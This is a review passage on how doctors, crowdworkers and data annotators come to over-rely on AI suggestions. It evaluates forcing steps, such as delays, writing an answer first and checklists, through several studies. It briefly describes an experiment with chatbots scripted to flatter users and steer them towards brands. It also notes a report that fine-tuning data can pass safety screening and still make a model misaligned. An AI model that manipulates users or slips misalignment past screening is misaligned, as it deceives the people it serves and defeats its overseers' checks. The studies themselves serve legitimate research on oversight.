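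Biases occur among doctors, but how many errors they cause is much less clear. In *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016) reviewed 20 studies of 6,810 physicians and found links between biases and inaccurate diagnoses in 36.5% to 77% of case scenarios, but they rated 12 of the studies as low quality. In the three studies that covered the most biases, the frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%, which suggests that researchers were not measuring the same thing. Bias is also hard for a reviewer to recognise, because a doctor who doesn't know that a certain blood result rules out hepatitis will look like one who stopped thinking too early.

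Slowing doctors down has mostly not made them more accurate, which suggests that haste isn't the main problem. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) who were encouraged to slow down spent longer on the cases but were no more accurate. In another trial, emergency doctors did no better with more time and no interruptions. Sherbino and colleagues report that in their own research on a Canadian licensing exam, quicker diagnoses were more often right. That result is weak evidence, since hard cases both take longer and produce more errors.

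Reflection should also work better for people who know more. The same review describes an experiment in which deliberate thought made residents more accurate on complex cases and medical students less accurate. This fits the null results with students. However, Staal and colleagues found no significant differences between subgroups when they pooled the trials, so the evidence for this pattern comes from a few individual experiments.

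The best test of the knowledge argument is *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020), an experiment with 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Every resident first did a two-hour exercise on groups of diseases that resemble one another. Half the residents worked on causes of chronic diarrhoea and half on causes of jaundice. For each case, they wrote down a diagnosis, then listed the findings that supported it, the findings that counted against it, and the expected findings that were missing. They did the same for alternative diagnoses, picked out the features that distinguished the diagnoses, and compared their results with tables that experts had completed.

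A week later, the researchers tried to lead the residents into wrong diagnoses. Each resident read several cases with a diagnosis attached and judged how likely it was to be right. One of these cases was either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. In the same session, in what appeared to be a separate study, the residents diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled the bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six had other causes. The table gives average accuracy, where 1 means every diagnosis was right.

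| Earlier exercise | Cases resembling the one just seen | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Covered these diseases | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Covered the other group of diseases | 0.24 | 0.41 |

These results give both sides of the dispute some support. A single case seen earlier in the session cut accuracy from 0.41 to 0.24 among residents whose exercise had covered the other diseases, so the bias was real. These residents knew enough to do better, but an irrelevant memory interfered. However, residents who had recently studied the right diseases were not misled, even though nobody had told them to slow down or watch for bias.

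The result is more convincing because the comparison group did the same exercise on different diseases. If the exercise had taught a general habit of careful comparison, it would have protected those residents too. Specific knowledge of how one disease differs from another protected the residents who had it. Whether the protection lasts longer than a week is unknown, and even the protected residents got fewer than half of the cases right.

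Mamede and colleagues contrast this with earlier training in how to reason, which had not reduced errors when researchers measured them. They note that every method that had worked until then instructed doctors during the diagnosis, through checklists, prompts to reflect or computer support. So teaching people the facts that separate similar cases and intervening while they are deciding both seem workable, while general lessons about bias have the weakest record.

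Checking the 60-day deadline in the landlord draft requires knowledge of the statute. An annotator who lacks that knowledge won't gain it by pausing for a minute, so a forcing step can help only if it sends the annotator to the text of the law or puts that text on the screen. The draft's one-sidedness is different because the annotator already knows that a landlord might tell another story. A prompt to consider the opposite could plausibly be enough to make the annotator use that knowledge.

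### Wrong advice from a language model

In all of these trials the doctors formed their own diagnoses, whereas an annotator starts from a model's answer. A 2025 trial in Pakistan comes closer to the annotator's situation. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references, and were free to ignore the recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

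Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps proposed. Participating physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the planted-error group.

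These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases they were in, the loss on those cases was about 28 points, twice the overall figure. Reviewers who see errors in half their cases have more reason to be suspicious than reviewers who rarely see them, so the loss per error might be greater where errors are rare.

The physicians were still vulnerable even though all of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial didn't include any, so it can't show that the training was useless. Together with Sherbino's result, though, the trial suggests that advance training alone is not enough protection.

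The trial may show the effect of wrong information from any source, rather than from AI in particular. Both groups received advice under ChatGPT's name, and only its correctness differed. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same wrong diagnoses from, say, a senior colleague. The trial also had no group working without advice. Correct recommendations probably raised the error-free group's scores, so some of the 14-point difference may come from that help rather than from harm caused by following bad advice.

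Evidence suggests that other sources can mislead people in much the same way. Doctors anchor on the diagnosis in a triage note, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, and the way one doctor describes a patient at handover can bias the next. Mamede's residents made errors after reading about a different patient. Schroeder's annotators accepted suggested labels at similar rates whether or not the labels were marked as coming from an AI. Beck's participants, however, missed more errors if they viewed AI favourably. The source may therefore matter to some people, or people who view AI favourably may be more trusting in general.

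So the trial probably doesn't show a weakness specific to AI. A false deadline does the same damage whether the annotator believed it because they trust AI or because they tend to believe what is written down, but the reason affects the choice of remedy. If people tend to follow any suggestion they see first, teaching them about the failings of language models addresses only part of the problem, and it makes more sense to change when they see the suggestion.

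Some emergency doctors leave the nurse's notes unread until they have examined the patient, or ask colleagues not to reveal their diagnosis yet. Croskerry and colleagues call this exposure control, and in 2013 they knew of no published test of it. In breast screening, additional independent readings of mammograms modestly increased the number of cancers found, although some of that gain would come from any second reading, independent or not.

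## Forcing functions in AI-assisted decisions

Researchers have run several experiments on AI advice that resemble exposure control. Computers make this easier because they can withhold a suggestion until a person has thought about the case. Later papers often cite the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who tested three forcing steps on people changing the ingredients of a meal.

### Finding the carbohydrates

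Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient from a list of about ten, then chose a substitute from another list of about ten. Random guessing would find the carbohydrate source 10% of the time and get the whole swap right 1% of the time.

The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes. For 75% of the meals, it identified the right ingredient to remove. For the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next most carbohydrates, which was a low-carbohydrate food. A participant could catch this mistake by looking at the plate.

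Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour. The three forcing designs used the same suggestion and explanation but delayed them. In one, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could update it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image.

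The analysis covered 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person used two designs and completed 12 scored meals with each, including three with a wrong suggestion. The table shows how well they found the carbohydrate source.

| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
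| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake, AI wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately answered correctly only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who worked on the same meals without AI. Forcing functions recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost, but people still followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions.

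The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. This is surprising if anchoring is the main problem, because only the design with an initial choice guaranteed that people formed a judgement before they saw the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people decided better when they committed first. Their own experiment may have had too few participants to detect differences among the three designs.

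The results for the whole swap were weaker. On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 3% to 9%, compared with 18% for people without AI. Participants with a forcing step more often noticed which food was the problem, but many then chose a poor substitute. An annotator could similarly doubt the 60-day deadline in the landlord draft but replace it with another wrong number.

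### The cost when the AI is right

Over all meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). Participants did much better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse on the others. The published tables don't give accuracy for the meals where the AI was right, but it follows from the other figures:

suggestion shown at once: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

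forcing step: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Forcing functions gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 where it was right. Perhaps some people who had already thought of an answer kept it when the AI gave a better one.

These two numbers give a rough break-even point. If p is the share of suggestions that are wrong, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, forcing pays when

19 × p > 5 × (1 − p), or p > 5 ÷ 24 ≈ 21%

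At the rates in this experiment, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of suggestions were wrong. If 100 of a project's 1,000 drafts were faulty, a forcing step would lead annotators to handle 19 more of the faulty drafts correctly and 45 more of the sound ones incorrectly.

This estimate uses rounded averages that the researchers had statistically adjusted, and the overall difference between 56% and 57% was not significant. Rounding alone could put the break-even point anywhere from about 16% to 25%. Given sampling error, forcing might have lowered performance by more than 10 points where the AI was right, or not at all. The break-even point also depends on the measure, and the same calculation for the whole swap gives about 44%, because forcing produced a smaller gain and a similar loss.

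The assumption of equal costs is also doubtful for training data, where a missed error usually does more harm than a needless change. If a missed error is k times as costly, the condition becomes

p > 5 ÷ (5 + 19k)

With k = 5, forcing has a net benefit once about 5% of drafts are faulty. Needless changes may also do less harm in text than in the meal task, where rejecting a correct suggestion always produced a wrong answer. An annotator who rewrites a sound paragraph often produces another sound one. In the translation study by Minder and colleagues, field experts replaced sound text with another sound version three times as often as they made it worse.

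The calculation leaves out the annotator's time. The Italian annotator who edited 39 dialogues an hour would edit about 29 with a 30-second wait before each one. A project with few faulty drafts might benefit more from using that time for a second review of its riskiest conversations.

Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using the strongest forcing steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Even if 10% of all drafts are faulty, the rate might be 30% among drafts that cite a law or give a dose. A step that isn't worthwhile across the whole queue could then be worthwhile for those drafts. This requires predicting which drafts are risky, but the predictions don't have to be very accurate to help.

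### Need for cognition and the ratings

People differ in how much they seek and enjoy mental effort, a stable tendency that psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median score. The table shows results for meals where the AI was wrong, with the suggestion shown immediately and with a forcing step.

| Outcome, AI wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
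|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Got the whole swap right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Followed the AI on the source | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Made a different mistake on the source | 16% → 15% | 38% → 39% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who like to think (those with a high need for cognition), and warn that it could widen the gap between them and people who don't. The evidence for this is mixed. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the carbohydrate source, but only the group with high need for cognition improved significantly at the whole swap. The researchers tested each group separately, though, and the difference between that group's 9-point gain and the other's 3-point gain could be due to chance in samples of this size.

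Oddly, people with high need for cognition followed the wrong suggestions more often than the others did, in 77% of cases against 50%. They were better at the task overall, so they probably weren't careless. The others made many more mistakes of their own, which left fewer cases in which they could agree with the AI. A project that counted only how often annotators accepted faulty drafts could therefore overestimate how independent its weaker annotators were.

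*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* identifies need for cognition as an especially relevant individual difference, citing earlier findings that high scorers benefit more from forcing. This would be a reason to test a forcing step on an annotation project's own staff, since volunteers who enjoy puzzles might respond better to it. It is a poor reason to screen annotators by questionnaire, because high and low scorers made similar gains at finding the source.

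Average ratings hardly differed between the forcing designs and those that showed the suggestion at once, although Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The only significant difference was that participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, but these differences could be due to chance, and participants found the task about equally difficult either way.

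The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted or liked their system more did worse when it was wrong. Causation could run in either direction, because someone who catches an AI's mistakes has a good reason to trust it less.

Dislike of forcing was clearer among people with high need for cognition. Their average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their preference from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other group's ratings did not change significantly. So the people who liked forcing less gained at least as much from it as anyone else. If the same happens with annotators, complaints from a project's most thoughtful people would not show that a step is useless. Managers would still have reason to take the complaints seriously, since annotators who resent a step may look for ways around it.

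### Reviewing plans for longer text

The meal task was multiple choice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most tasks in research on overreliance are too. Ghosh and colleagues came closer to open-ended text by asking 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to review an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw the AI's proposed steps and the resulting draft. Apart from a short warm-up, the drafts ran from 118 to 651 words.

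The researchers planted one error in each of three of the five plans and let it carry through to the draft. One plan lacked an essential step, another had a wrong step, and the third had irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, went through a forcing step, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

In one forcing exercise, called Assumptions, participants picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when choosing it. They could select from suggested assumptions or write their own. In another exercise, called WhatIf, participants picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

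People who did the Assumptions exercise were least likely to accept faulty work, and people who did WhatIf were most likely to. This difference was significant, but no forcing step differed significantly from the control group on this measure. The headline finding that Assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore mainly means that it worked better than WhatIf. The test also seems to have treated three judgements from each person as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

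Ghosh and colleagues' second analysis, which allowed for repeated judgements and for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict their first. The assumptions condition had produced the most accurate feedback in the simple comparison, but in the adjusted model its odds of accurate feedback were less than half the control group's (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002).

The model's outcome may have been coded backwards, so that higher numbers meant less accurate feedback. The adjusted model ranks the four groups in the reverse of their order in the simple comparison. It also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the error-free ones, although participants did worse on them, and it associates open-minded thinking with lower accuracy. Reversing the outcome would resolve all three oddities, and the Assumptions group would then do significantly better than the group with no forcing.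 This is a guess from the pattern of results. Unless the researchers clarify the point, the experiment is weak evidence that forcing helps with plans and somewhat better evidence that the choice of question matters.

The two questions differed in how specific they were, as well as in the kind of reasoning they called for. GPT-4o wrote the answer options for Assumptions, including one distractor, separately for each step of each plan, while WhatIf used a standard template. So people in the Assumptions group read specific statements about the plan they were reviewing, some of which may have pointed towards the planted error. For the landlord draft, an option such as "the AI assumed that the tenant's account is complete" would nearly reveal that the draft is one-sided, while "what would happen if this part were wrong?" would not.

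Participants again misjudged what helped them, rating the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, even though the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, both exercises prompted participants to return to the source material, including some who had barely looked at it before. This is encouraging for annotation, where checking a source is often the only way to find a factual error. However, as in the SLOW interviews, a researcher's presence may have made people check more.

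### Editing replies for a fine-tuning set

The experiment closest to annotation took place at IBM. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) tested forcing steps on people who edited model-written replies of the kind used to fine-tune a customer-support model. The 34 participants did the same task as annotators, but they were company employees, about a quarter of them from human resources, and not professional annotators.

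Each participant worked on eight conversations about company policies, such as parental leave and hotel bookings. For each one, they saw the conversation so far, a policy document averaging about 555 words, and a reply drafted by a language model. They then submitted a final reply, using as much or as little of the draft as they liked. Four of the eight drafts were unfaithful to the document, and most of these would have seemed reasonable to someone who didn't check it.

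The researchers gave each participant one of three aids on half of the tasks. "Formulate" required them to write their own reply before they saw the draft. "Read First" showed them the policy document before the rest of the task. "Highlight" coloured the sentences in the document most similar to the draft. Only Formulate is a forcing function in the strict sense used by Ghosh and colleagues, because people can ignore highlights or click past a document.

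Four of the researchers scored the replies on six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. Replies averaged 5.8 when the draft was sound and 4.3 when it was faulty, and none of the aids significantly reduced that gap. The aids did not significantly improve overall quality either (p = 0.08), although Ashktorab and colleagues credit them with doing so.

This is the most relevant negative result so far, but not a strong one. With 34 people split among three aids, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The faulty drafts were also always for the same four conversations, and harder questions in those conversations may explain part of the gap in quality. For one question, the right reply was that the agent did not know how much leave the customer would get and that the customer should ask a manager. Many people would find that harder to write than a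 plain answer from the document.

There was also little overreliance to reduce. Participants used text from faulty drafts in only 13% of cases, compared with 92% for sound drafts. They had the policy document beside them and instructions to check the draft against it, and half the drafts were wrong. The drafts came from versions of Flan-T5, a much weaker model than current ones. An annotator who has a fluent draft, has no statute on the screen and has just reviewed a long run of good drafts would probably accept more errors.

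How people used the faulty drafts is at least as interesting as the averages. One of the model's drafts contained the false statement that a customer could use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel booking. One participant kept that statement and added the correct rule, that such bookings go on a personal card, so the final reply contradicted itself. A multiple-choice experiment can't produce this kind of error, because participants have to choose one answer.

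Writing a reply first did not always protect people from being misled by the model's draft. One participant in the Formulate group first told the customer that they did not have the information. After seeing the model's faulty draft, the participant replaced that statement with the draft's warning about losing benefits. An initial answer may offer little protection if the person isn't confident in it and the draft is worded confidently.

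Ashktorab and colleagues also suspect that forcing had a side effect. On tasks where no aid appeared, participants in the Formulate group used the draft in 61% of cases, compared with 42% in the Highlight group. Perhaps people who had to write some replies from scratch saved effort on the rest. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), so this is only a possibility, but a project that forces checks on only some drafts should measure errors in the others too.

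### Manipulative and biased advice

Some faults in a conversation are harder to point to than a factual error. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that steer people through flattery, favouritism towards a brand and similar tactics. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use these tactics. A separate program monitored the conversation and, for some participants, displayed a warning when it detected a tactic. Other participants received a briefing about the tactics beforehand. The warning and the briefing each had two versions, one of which also required the participant to respond.

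Without any help, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. A timely warning reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the result with no help or with the warning alone. So the experiment doesn't show that requiring a response made the warning less effective, but there is no sign that the requirement helped. Neither version of the briefing significantly reduced compliance, much like the seminar that Sherbino and colleagues gave to medical students.

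Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative turn, and participants flagged only 4% of the cases of sycophancy, in which the chatbot flatters or agrees too readily. The landlord draft's one-sidedness is a similar fault. Annotators may notice it more easily because the reply was written for someone else and the flattery isn't aimed at them. Still, annotators asked to report anything wrong would probably catch the deadline more often than the one-sidedness, which is another reason to ask them specifically about the other party's view.

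Forcing also failed in a 2026 experiment on psychiatric risk by Vejandla and colleagues, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe. In it, 373 people judged the risk of violence with the help of biased AI recommendations. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This partly supports the idea that forcing depends on a person's willingness to think, but forcing failed overall here, whereas in the meal experiment it helped both groups find the source.

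Bias may be especially hard to correct by thinking longer about one case. If an AI recommends a harsher response slightly too often for one group of people, each recommendation can look defensible, and the bias shows only across many cases. An annotator who reviews landlord disputes one at a time has the same difficulty, because the drafts might favour tenants in nine disputes out of ten and no single draft would show it. Comparing a batch of drafts would probably work better than pausing before each one.

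Changing how the AI presents its output may also help more than a pause. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

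### Why some steps helped and others did not

No meta-analysis appears to have pooled these AI experiments as Staal and colleagues pooled the medical ones, and the tasks differ so much that an average might not mean much. These differences suggest some reasons why forcing helps in some experiments and fails in others.

The benefit of forcing most plausibly depends on whether people could have found the right answer without the AI. In the meal task, they found it about half the time on their own but only 8% of the time with the AI's suggestion, so forcing could recover a lot of lost accuracy. At IBM, people mostly rejected the faulty drafts anyway. If annotators would get a deadline wrong even without the draft, forcing has no lost accuracy to recover.

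Before building a forcing function, a project could test whether one might help. It could give some annotators the user's message and the sources without a draft, and check how often they avoid errors that other annotators miss when editing the draft. A large gap would mean that the draft is misleading annotators and that forcing might help. If both groups make the same errors, annotators need better sources or more knowledge. The effort of checking also matters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance only when using them to check the AI took less effort than solving the task.

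The information a forcing step gives people may matter as much as the interruption. The Assumptions exercise gave people specific statements about a plan, and the timely warning alerted them to a tactic as it occurred. The generic prompts of WhatIf and SLOW did not help. Some forcing functions may therefore work by supplying information rather than by making people think, which would be a problem for the theory behind them. Requiring people to respond to the chatbot warning added effort but no information, and had no clear benefit. The meal experiment is the best counterexample, because its forcing designs reduced overreliance even though they changed only the timing of the suggestion. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* offers another, since partial explanations reduced overreliance there while providing less information than full ones.

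The comparison group also affects how large the benefit looks. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with suggestions that came with explanations, which some earlier studies had found to increase overreliance. They had no group that saw a suggestion without an explanation. Annotators usually see drafts without explanations, so the gain from a forcing step could be smaller for them than the 19 points in the meal task.

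These experiments were also short. The meal task took about 15 minutes, the IBM task about 30, and the sessions on writing plans about an hour. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times, although changing a warning's appearance can slow this decline. An effect measured over a dozen meals could fade well before an annotator finishes a week of drafts.

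## Where annotators' errors differ from those of clinicians and decision makers

Nearly all the evidence on forcing steps comes from people doing work other than annotation. The table compares annotators with clinicians and with the decision makers in the AI experiments, who were mostly volunteers recruited online. Annotation projects vary a lot, so the last column describes a common arrangement.

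| Feature | Clinicians | Decision makers in AI experiments | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | One diagnosis or treatment | Usually one choice from a short list | A long text with several possible faults, or none |
| Right answer | Usually exists, and may emerge later | The researcher fixed it in advance | Exists for facts, but depends on guidelines for balance and tone |
| Knowledge | Trained, and often know the patient | Little needed | Sometimes less than the model's on specialist subjects |
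| Volume and pay | Many cases a day, as part of a job | A dozen or so cases, for a small sum | Hundreds of drafts, paid by the hour or by the piece |
| Feedback | Slow and patchy | Varies | Usually little, and seldom about one missed fault |
| Who bears the harm | A patient they have met | Nobody | Strangers who use a later model |

### One answer or a page of prose

Participants in the meal experiment had one main question to answer, so a forcing step could make them think about it first. An annotator reviewing a draft has to answer many questions at once. Suppose a reply contains three faults and the annotator has a 70% chance of noticing each, independently. The chance of catching all three is 0.7³, or 34%, so about two in three such replies would enter the training set with at least one fault. If a forcing step raised the chance of noticing each fault to 80%, the chance of catching all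 three would still be only 51%.

Annotators may also stop looking once they find one fault, like Croskerry's doctor who stops after finding the first broken bone. An annotator who corrects the 60-day deadline in the landlord draft has improved it and may feel finished. Nobody seems to have measured this in annotators, but if it happens, a single general pause per draft won't help much. Separate questions about the facts, the other party and the missing information would probably work better.

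Some clinicians now review long drafts too, because software listens to consultations and writes the notes. *For the record*, a review of this technology, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a much better result than most of the editing studies would suggest, but the clinicians had presumably been at the consultation and could compare the note with what they remembered. In one simulation, clinicians also took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note, about three times as long as the annotator of the Italian dialogues spent on each dialogue.

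Another problem is that some questions have no settled answer. A draft that says "60 days" is wrong because the statute allows 30, but how much doubt a reply should express about a tenant's story is a matter of policy, and two careful annotators could disagree about it. If the guidelines don't cover the point, a forcing step may make both annotators think longer without bringing them closer to agreement. The project first has to decide how much doubt it wants replies to express.

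Even experts find small errors of judgement hard to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also objected to 10% of the correct ones. Annotators are therefore likely to pass a draft that is slightly too sympathetic to the tenant more often than one that calls the landlord a thief.

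### Expertise, workload and pay

A doctor often knows things about a patient that a model doesn't, but an annotator reviewing a legal or medical draft may know less than the model, so relying on their own judgement is risky. If drafts give the right deadline 90% of the time and an annotator remembers it correctly 60% of the time, always using the annotator's answer would raise the error rate from 10% to 40%. This is another reason for a forcing step to have annotators check a source.

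Expertise protects less than one might hope, though. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Although 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately.

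This simulation was small, but the physicians did almost the same job as annotators and made the mistakes one would expect of annotators. That suggests the task explains a good part of the difference between the groups. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies available to them. A clinician at work can ignore the draft and type a short answer, whereas Biro's physicians, like annotators, had been asked to process drafts.

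Annotators are not necessarily more rushed than physicians. Primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. The Italian annotator had 92 seconds per dialogue. Many inbox messages need no reply (80% got none at the New York system), so physicians have more than 36 seconds for each one they answer. Still, a 30-second pause before every item would be hard to accept in either job.

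Annotators differ from clinicians and decision makers in how the pause affects their income. If a project pays by the piece, adding 30 seconds to a 92-second task cuts an annotator's hourly earnings by about a quarter, which gives the annotator a strong reason to get past the step quickly. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, mention that some crowdworkers who write test questions respond to pay in a similar way, reusing the same pattern to work faster. A project that adds a forcing step should at least pay for the time it takes.

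Higher pay alone may not make annotators more careful. Beck and colleagues review earlier studies in which higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels, while pay for performance sometimes increased engagement and sometimes had no effect. These studies mostly concern short labelling tasks, so they don't show whether better pay would lead annotators to look up a statute.

### Feedback and distance from harm

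A doctor who misses a blood clot may find out when the patient comes back, but an annotator who misses a false deadline in a draft will almost certainly never find out, because the draft becomes one of many thousands of training examples and any effect appears months later in another conversation. A second reviewer may correct the draft, but the first annotator doesn't always see the correction. Without feedback, annotators can't learn which kinds of fault they overlook or tell whether a forcing step is helping them.

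Annotators might also be less careful than clinicians because they are further from any harm their errors cause, but there is little evidence for this. In the experiments on diagnosis, clinicians mostly worked on written cases where nobody could be hurt, and the physicians in Qazi's study still followed bad advice. Annotators' distance from harm makes them more like the participants in these experiments than working doctors are. Results from written cases may therefore apply better to annotation than to a hospital ward, where the stakes already give people a reason to stop and think.

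### Six ways to miss a fault

The forcing step a draft needs also depends on the draft's faults. The table sorts these faults by why reviewers overlook them. The last column is an inference from the studies of related tasks.

| Kind of fault | Example | Why reviewers miss it | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface slip | A typing error or repeated sentence | Haste | A short pause may be enough |
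| Factual error | The 60-day deadline | It reads as smoothly as the truth | Looking at a source |
| Broken guideline | A verdict on disputed facts, if the project forbids it | The reviewer forgets or misreads the rule | A question that applies the rule to this draft |
| Omission | No question about where the flat is | Nothing on the screen looks wrong | A list of what the reply needs |
| Unwarranted agreement | Treating the tenant's story as established | The reply seems kind and helpful | Imagining the other party's account |
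| Pattern across drafts | Siding with tenants in nine disputes out of ten | Each reply is defensible | Comparing a batch |

The landlord draft has a factual error, an omission and an unwarranted agreement. Its one-sidedness could also break a guideline, if the project has a rule about disputed facts, and could be part of a wider pattern. These categories overlap, and they are mainly useful for showing that no single pause or question is likely to catch every error. Beck's participants caught most digit slips but fewer than a third of the errors that required applying a definition.

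Tests of AI reviewers give a similar ranking. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a language model reviewing documents, code and scripts in a fresh session found 48% of factual errors but only 13% of contextual ones. A model doesn't get bored or want to finish early, so the similar ranking suggests that some errors are simply harder to find, though models and people may miss them for different reasons.

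Omissions seem to be especially hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. *For the record* makes the same point about clinicians, who have to recognise what is missing from an AI-written note. A reviewer can do that only by comparing the text with some idea of what a complete version would contain.

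This may be a good use for a plain checklist. The catheter checklist worked because it reminded staff of steps they already knew, and many annotators would agree, if asked, that a reply about tenancy law depends on where the tenant lives. Models also fail to ask for such details fairly often. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and found that AI-drafted replies frequently skipped follow-up questions. A project could add "what information does the reply need first?" to its checks with some confidence that it will be useful.

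Unwarranted agreement is hard to catch for a different reason. A warm reply that accepts the tenant's account is pleasant to read, and an annotator judging helpfulness might even prefer it. This may partly explain why participants in Poonsiriwong's chatbot experiment flagged so little sycophancy. A general instruction to check for errors probably won't help much if the annotator doesn't regard agreement as an error.

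A check that looks at one draft at a time cannot detect patterns across drafts. Gill and colleagues demonstrated this by having GPT-4 Turbo write questions and small changes to passages for two reading-comprehension tests. The items looked fairly good when judged individually. For one test, 73% of the questions met the guidelines, and for the other, 89% did. Language researchers also generally preferred the model's passage changes to those people had written. But the machine-written tests were easier for language models than the originals, and the models ranked differently on the two versions. The set as a whole had lost something that a person approving items one at a time would have had little chance of noticing.

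In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that fine-tuning data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Harsh marks and lenient marks

The direction of an error can matter as well as its kind. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one marked exercise each. The exercise had five answers, and an on-screen list showed which were correct. Every exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2.

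The teachers then gave their own mark. The table shows how far it was, on average, from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5, fair mark 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (5, fair mark 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

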